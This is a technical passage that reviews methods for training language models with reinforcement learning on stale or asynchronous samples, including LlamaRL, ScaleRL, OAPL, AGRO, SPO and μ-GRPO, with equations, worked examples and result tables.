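Periodic refreshing still leaves the training processors idle during each round of sampling. Asynchronous training avoids this. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested it on models with up to 8 billion parameters. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system that Meta used in post-training Llama 3.

In LlamaRL, one group of GPUs generates responses while another trains on earlier ones. At the end of each step, the system copies the new weights directly from the training GPUs' memory to the generating GPUs' memory. This takes 1.2 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 112 seconds in OpenRLHF, so copying weights need not add much time. If a response is very long, the system stores the unfinished response and resumes it in the next step, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

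The comparison system ran the two stages one after the other on the same GPUs. Both systems had the same number of GPUs and processed 2,048 responses per step.

| Llama 3.1 model | GPUs | Step time, in turn | Step time, LlamaRL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 256 | 22.5 s | 8.9 s | 2.5 times |
| 70B | 256 | 82.3 s | 20.7 s | 4.0 times |
| 405B | 1,024 | 635.8 s | 59.5 s | 10.7 times |

Overlapping two stages can at most double the speed if the stages stay the same, so most of the speedup for the largest model must come from something else. When generation and training shared GPUs, they also shared memory, and each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model had to be spread over 64 GPUs. With the two jobs on separate GPUs, 16 per copy were enough. That alone cut the step to 100.5 seconds, 6.3 times as fast. Generating in FP8, with 8 GPUs per copy, accounts for the rest of the speedup.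 (The 70-billion-parameter figure also includes FP8 generation.) Much of the time that sampling seemed to add in the slower system therefore came from making it share hardware with training.

LlamaRL corrects for old samples with truncated importance sampling, using a cap between 2 and 10. The same correction also covers the mismatch between training and inference. On more varied training data, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models were sporadically unstable without the correction and stable with it.

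The evidence on quality is narrower than the evidence on speed. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, did about as well with asynchronous training as with synchronous training. The 70-billion-parameter model improved too little on this dataset for a useful comparison, and *LlamaRL* reports no such comparison for the 405-billion-parameter model, where the speed-up was greatest.

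### How much lag is best?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked at how asynchronous designs behave in long runs. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. To compare designs, they fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved after $C$ GPU-hours of training:

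$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. The final recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at about 2,500 GPU-hours and $B=1.92$. By the formula, this run would make 93% of its total gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the curve makes it possible to tell whether a design learns more slowly or has a lower ceiling, which can't be determined by comparing scores after a fixed number of updates.

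They compared two ways of using old samples. In the first, the model generates a large batch and the trainer performs up to eight updates on it, as PPO does. In the second, called PipelineRL, the generators send responses to the trainer continuously and receive new weights after every update, even halfway through a response. The trainer pauses if it gets too far ahead of the generators.

Both designs reached similar ceilings, but PipelineRL needed less computation because its processors were idle less often. Khatri and colleagues adopted a maximum lag of eight updates, although a limit of four did equally well. In an appendix, they suggest that PipelineRL also raises the ceiling because its samples stay closer to the current model. But when they restored the older design in the final recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than their error margin of 0.02.

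Numerical precision had a larger effect in the early experiments. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces training-inference mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this fix from the final recipe, which also used a more robust loss called CISPO, changed the ceiling by no more than the error margin. CISPO is a policy gradient with capped importance ratios, much like LlamaRL's loss.

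Khatri and colleagues link many of their unstable runs to responses that hit the length limit. When the software cut off 10–15% of responses, performance typically declined and did not recover. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL, fewer than 5% of responses were cut off for more than 90% of training. The run was stable for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours on samples up to eight updates old, and the model's score closely followed the curve fitted to the first half of the run.

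### OAPL: a target set by the sampling model

LlamaRL and ScaleRL still rely on importance ratios, which become noisier as the model moves away from its samples. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, remove the ratios from the loss. Their method is Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL). It starts from the objective

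$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy in the sampling software, which may be many updates old. This looks like the RLHF objective, but the penalty is for moving away from the sampling model instead of the reference policy. The same closed-form optimum applies with $\mu$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and taking its logarithm gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

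The right-hand side of the first equation is the optimal advantage. It tells the trainer exactly how much more or less likely each response should become. OAPL therefore minimises the squared difference between the two sides:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

The estimate $\hat V$ comes from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, so the method needs no value function.

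If the 90% and 10% in the earlier example are now the sampling model's probabilities for responses A and B, the rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta=0.5$, then the optimal value is $0.5\log(0.9+0.1e^2)\approx0.247$.

| Response | Probability when sampled | Reward | Optimal advantage | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.247 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.753 | 0.45 |

Just after sampling, the model being trained is the same as the sampling model, so the log-ratio is 0 for both responses. The squared errors are 0.061 for A and 0.567 for B. Both reach zero when B's probability rises to 45%, because $0.5\log(0.45/0.10)\approx0.753$. If more updates on the same samples raised B to 60%, the left-hand side would be 0.896, above the 0.753 target, and the loss would push B back down, whereas PPO's clipping would only stop pushing B up.

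Each response has its own target, so if the value estimate is right, the loss has the same minimum whether B makes up a tenth of the data or half of it. OAPL therefore needs no importance ratio to correct the proportions. The target also accounts for training-inference mismatch, because $\mu$ is the probability that the sampling software recorded.

The value estimate can be inaccurate. In the example, 43% of groups of eight would contain no B. For those groups, $\hat V$ is 0 and the loss pushes A toward staying at 90%, which opposes the updates from the other groups. Larger groups reduce this error.

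Another limitation, more important for RLHF, is that OAPL limits how far the model moves in one round but not how far it moves in total. After each round of sampling, OAPL penalises movement away from the newer model, so in the example B's probability would rise from 10% to 45% in the first round, 86% in the second and 98% in the third. Allowing this much movement is reasonable if the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. With a learned reward model, repeated rounds could lead to over-optimisation unless the developer also penalised drift from the reference policy.

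### OAPL's results with very old samples

Ritter and colleagues first used OAPL and GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. For OAPL, they copied the weights to the sampling software every 50 updates, while GRPO used samples at most one update old and corrected for mismatch. Over three runs of each method, OAPL had higher average accuracy on all three benchmarks. It also learned more steadily, and its policy stayed more varied. OAPL training remained stable when they copied the weights only every 100 updates.

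The comparison favoured OAPL in one respect, because Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of its two $\beta$ values and reported the best. They used $\beta=1$ in the value estimate and $\beta=0.001$ in the squared error, so the derivation above, which has a single $\beta$, only approximates their loss. Even with $\beta=0.001$, the target changes each token's probability only slightly in a long response, because the log-ratio is summed over all the tokens. If half the answers in a group are correct, a correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and a target log-ratio of $0.38/0.001=380$. Over 10,000 tokens, that makes each token about 4% more likely on average.

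The second experiment used much older samples. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each programming problem in the training set, and OAPL made one pass over them, about 400 updates, without new samples. The updated model then wrote solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and training made four passes over those solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or about 580,000 if its shorter early responses each count as half.

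DeepCoder's developers reported 60.6% on this benchmark, but Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce that score, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves. They also reported only the best of OAPL's four checkpoints from the second round. The evidence that OAPL matches DeepCoder's quality is therefore weaker than the evidence that it uses fewer samples.

These results show that the harm from old samples depends on the loss. They do not show how much of OAPL's advantage comes from its loss, because Ritter and colleagues did not run GRPO with the same 50-update interval. They also do not show that sampling is unnecessary. Even in the programming experiment, the model generated new responses after the first 400 updates and trained on them in the second round.

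### Keeping a fixed reference policy

Two related methods use the same closed form but centre it on the fixed reference policy, as RLHF does. The first is AGRO, from *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. It uses the fact that, for the best policy, the quantity

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example, with 90% and 10% now as the reference probabilities, it equals 0.247 for both A and B at the optimum. AGRO minimises the variance of this quantity over whatever responses are available. In practice it compares each response with the average of the others, so it doesn't have to estimate $V^*$.

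An ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty settles on the wrong policy if the same old data all comes from the reference policy and nothing corrects for this, even with a baseline. The reward adds a constant 0.09 to the gradient with respect to B's log-odds, while the KL penalty subtracts more as B becomes more likely. The two cancel when B's probability is about 23%, but the best policy gives B 45%, which is where AGRO's loss reaches its minimum. When the samples come from the current model, the two methods' gradients are the same apart from a constant factor.

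On MATH problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, offline AGRO beat an offline policy gradient with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the offline policy gradient's accuracy fell sharply after repeated passes over the data, which did not happen with on-policy sampling. When half the samples came from a buffer of older ones, the model learned more slowly but gained as much reward for a given drift from the reference policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues found much the same for summaries. AGRO can still become unstable with extremely off-policy data.

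Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, instead estimate the prompt's value once, before training. The value of a partial response after $t$ tokens is then

$$Q_t=\hat V(x)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

and training makes the value after the last token match the reward. In the example, B starts from 0.247, and its log-ratio should add 0.753 to reach its reward of 1. The policy thus serves as its own value function, which saves the memory that PPO needs for a separate one.

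Cohen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming contests. Their method, SPO, sent new weights to the sampling software after every 10 batches, whereas PPO sent them after every batch. This made training 85% faster. SPO could also learn from stored solutions, including ones written by people, generated by a larger model, or saved from earlier training runs. It did better when half its data came from these stored solutions than when it used only online samples.

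Models trained with SPO solved more problems than the PPO model when given ten attempts at each. With one attempt, the PPO model did better, solving 8.4% of problems, compared with 6.3% for SPO with stored solutions and 6.0% without them. The PPO model soon learned to give much the same solution every time, while the SPO models' solutions stayed more varied.

SPO's value estimates also take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 responses to each prompt before training. For the 31,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT, that would be about 25 million responses, nearly 100 times as many as OpenAI sampled in the whole run. A developer could sample fewer, but the estimates would be less accurate, especially for prompts where good responses are rare.

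### Repairing GRPO for old samples

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* presents μ-GRPO, which keeps GRPO's importance ratios but makes 1,024 updates after each round of sampling. It uses the wide clipping range of 0–5, which on its own would eventually cause training to collapse. To prevent this, μ-GRPO drops a low-scoring response entirely if any of its tokens is now less than a ten-thousandth as likely under the current model as when it was sampled. For example, a token whose probability fell from 20% to 0.001% would trigger this rule.

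The rule removes more than the unlikely token because dropping only such tokens did not prevent collapse in the paper's experiments. Dropping the tokens after them as well did prevent it. Once the current model has become very unlikely to write the beginning of a response, the rest is weak evidence of what the model would do now. GRPO still trains on those later tokens at nearly full strength, because each token's ratio does not include the probability of the text before it.

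The main tests trained five models on mathematics with verifiable rewards. Every run made 4,096 updates on the same number of responses. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and total training time.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per round | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
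| Qwen3 Base 1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3 Base 8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 points with the older samples. μ-GRPO recovered all of the loss for four models and most of it for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still ended 2 points below standard GRPO. Training with μ-GRPO was on average 1.5 times as fast as with standard GRPO.

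The number of responses was the same, so it cannot explain the saving. With only four rounds of sampling, the system rarely has to copy weights or switch between generating and training, and it can use the GPUs' full memory for generation. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, generation time fell from 21.3 to 7.9 hours. The rest of the training time also fell, from 36.9 to 18.0 hours, so other differences, such as shorter responses, may have contributed.

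The method also works when sampling runs in the background. With Qwen2.5 Math 7B, accuracy was almost the same under μ-GRPO with a maximum lag of 1,024 updates (47.7%) as under ordinary GRPO with a maximum lag of 4 (47.9%). The training GPUs spent 0.6% of their time waiting for samples, down from 24.2%, and the run took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3.

It still helped to refresh the samples occasionally. With the same 4,096 updates, average accuracy was 47.3% with eight rounds of sampling, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, copying the weights every 100 updates was enough to match online training, while never copying them lowered the MATH-500 score by about 5 points.

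### What model developers say they use

Developers of several well-known models already train on samples that are not completely fresh. According to Khatri and colleagues, MiniMax-M1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were trained with several updates on each large batch of samples, while Mistral's Magistral used the streaming PipelineRL design. All three reports date from 2025. In 2026, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* still described four updates per round as typical for GRPO, far fewer than the 1,024 it used.

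Developers also use different safeguards. MiniMax-M1 introduced the CISPO loss that ScaleRL later adopted. Ritter and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 discards responses that have become too unlikely under the current model, and that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a squared-error loss related to OAPL's but with a group average instead of $V^*$. These recipes are mostly for training reasoning, so they are better evidence about verifiable rewards than about human preferences. In the preference experiments above, the longest interval that worked was 10 updates, used by Lanchantin and colleagues.
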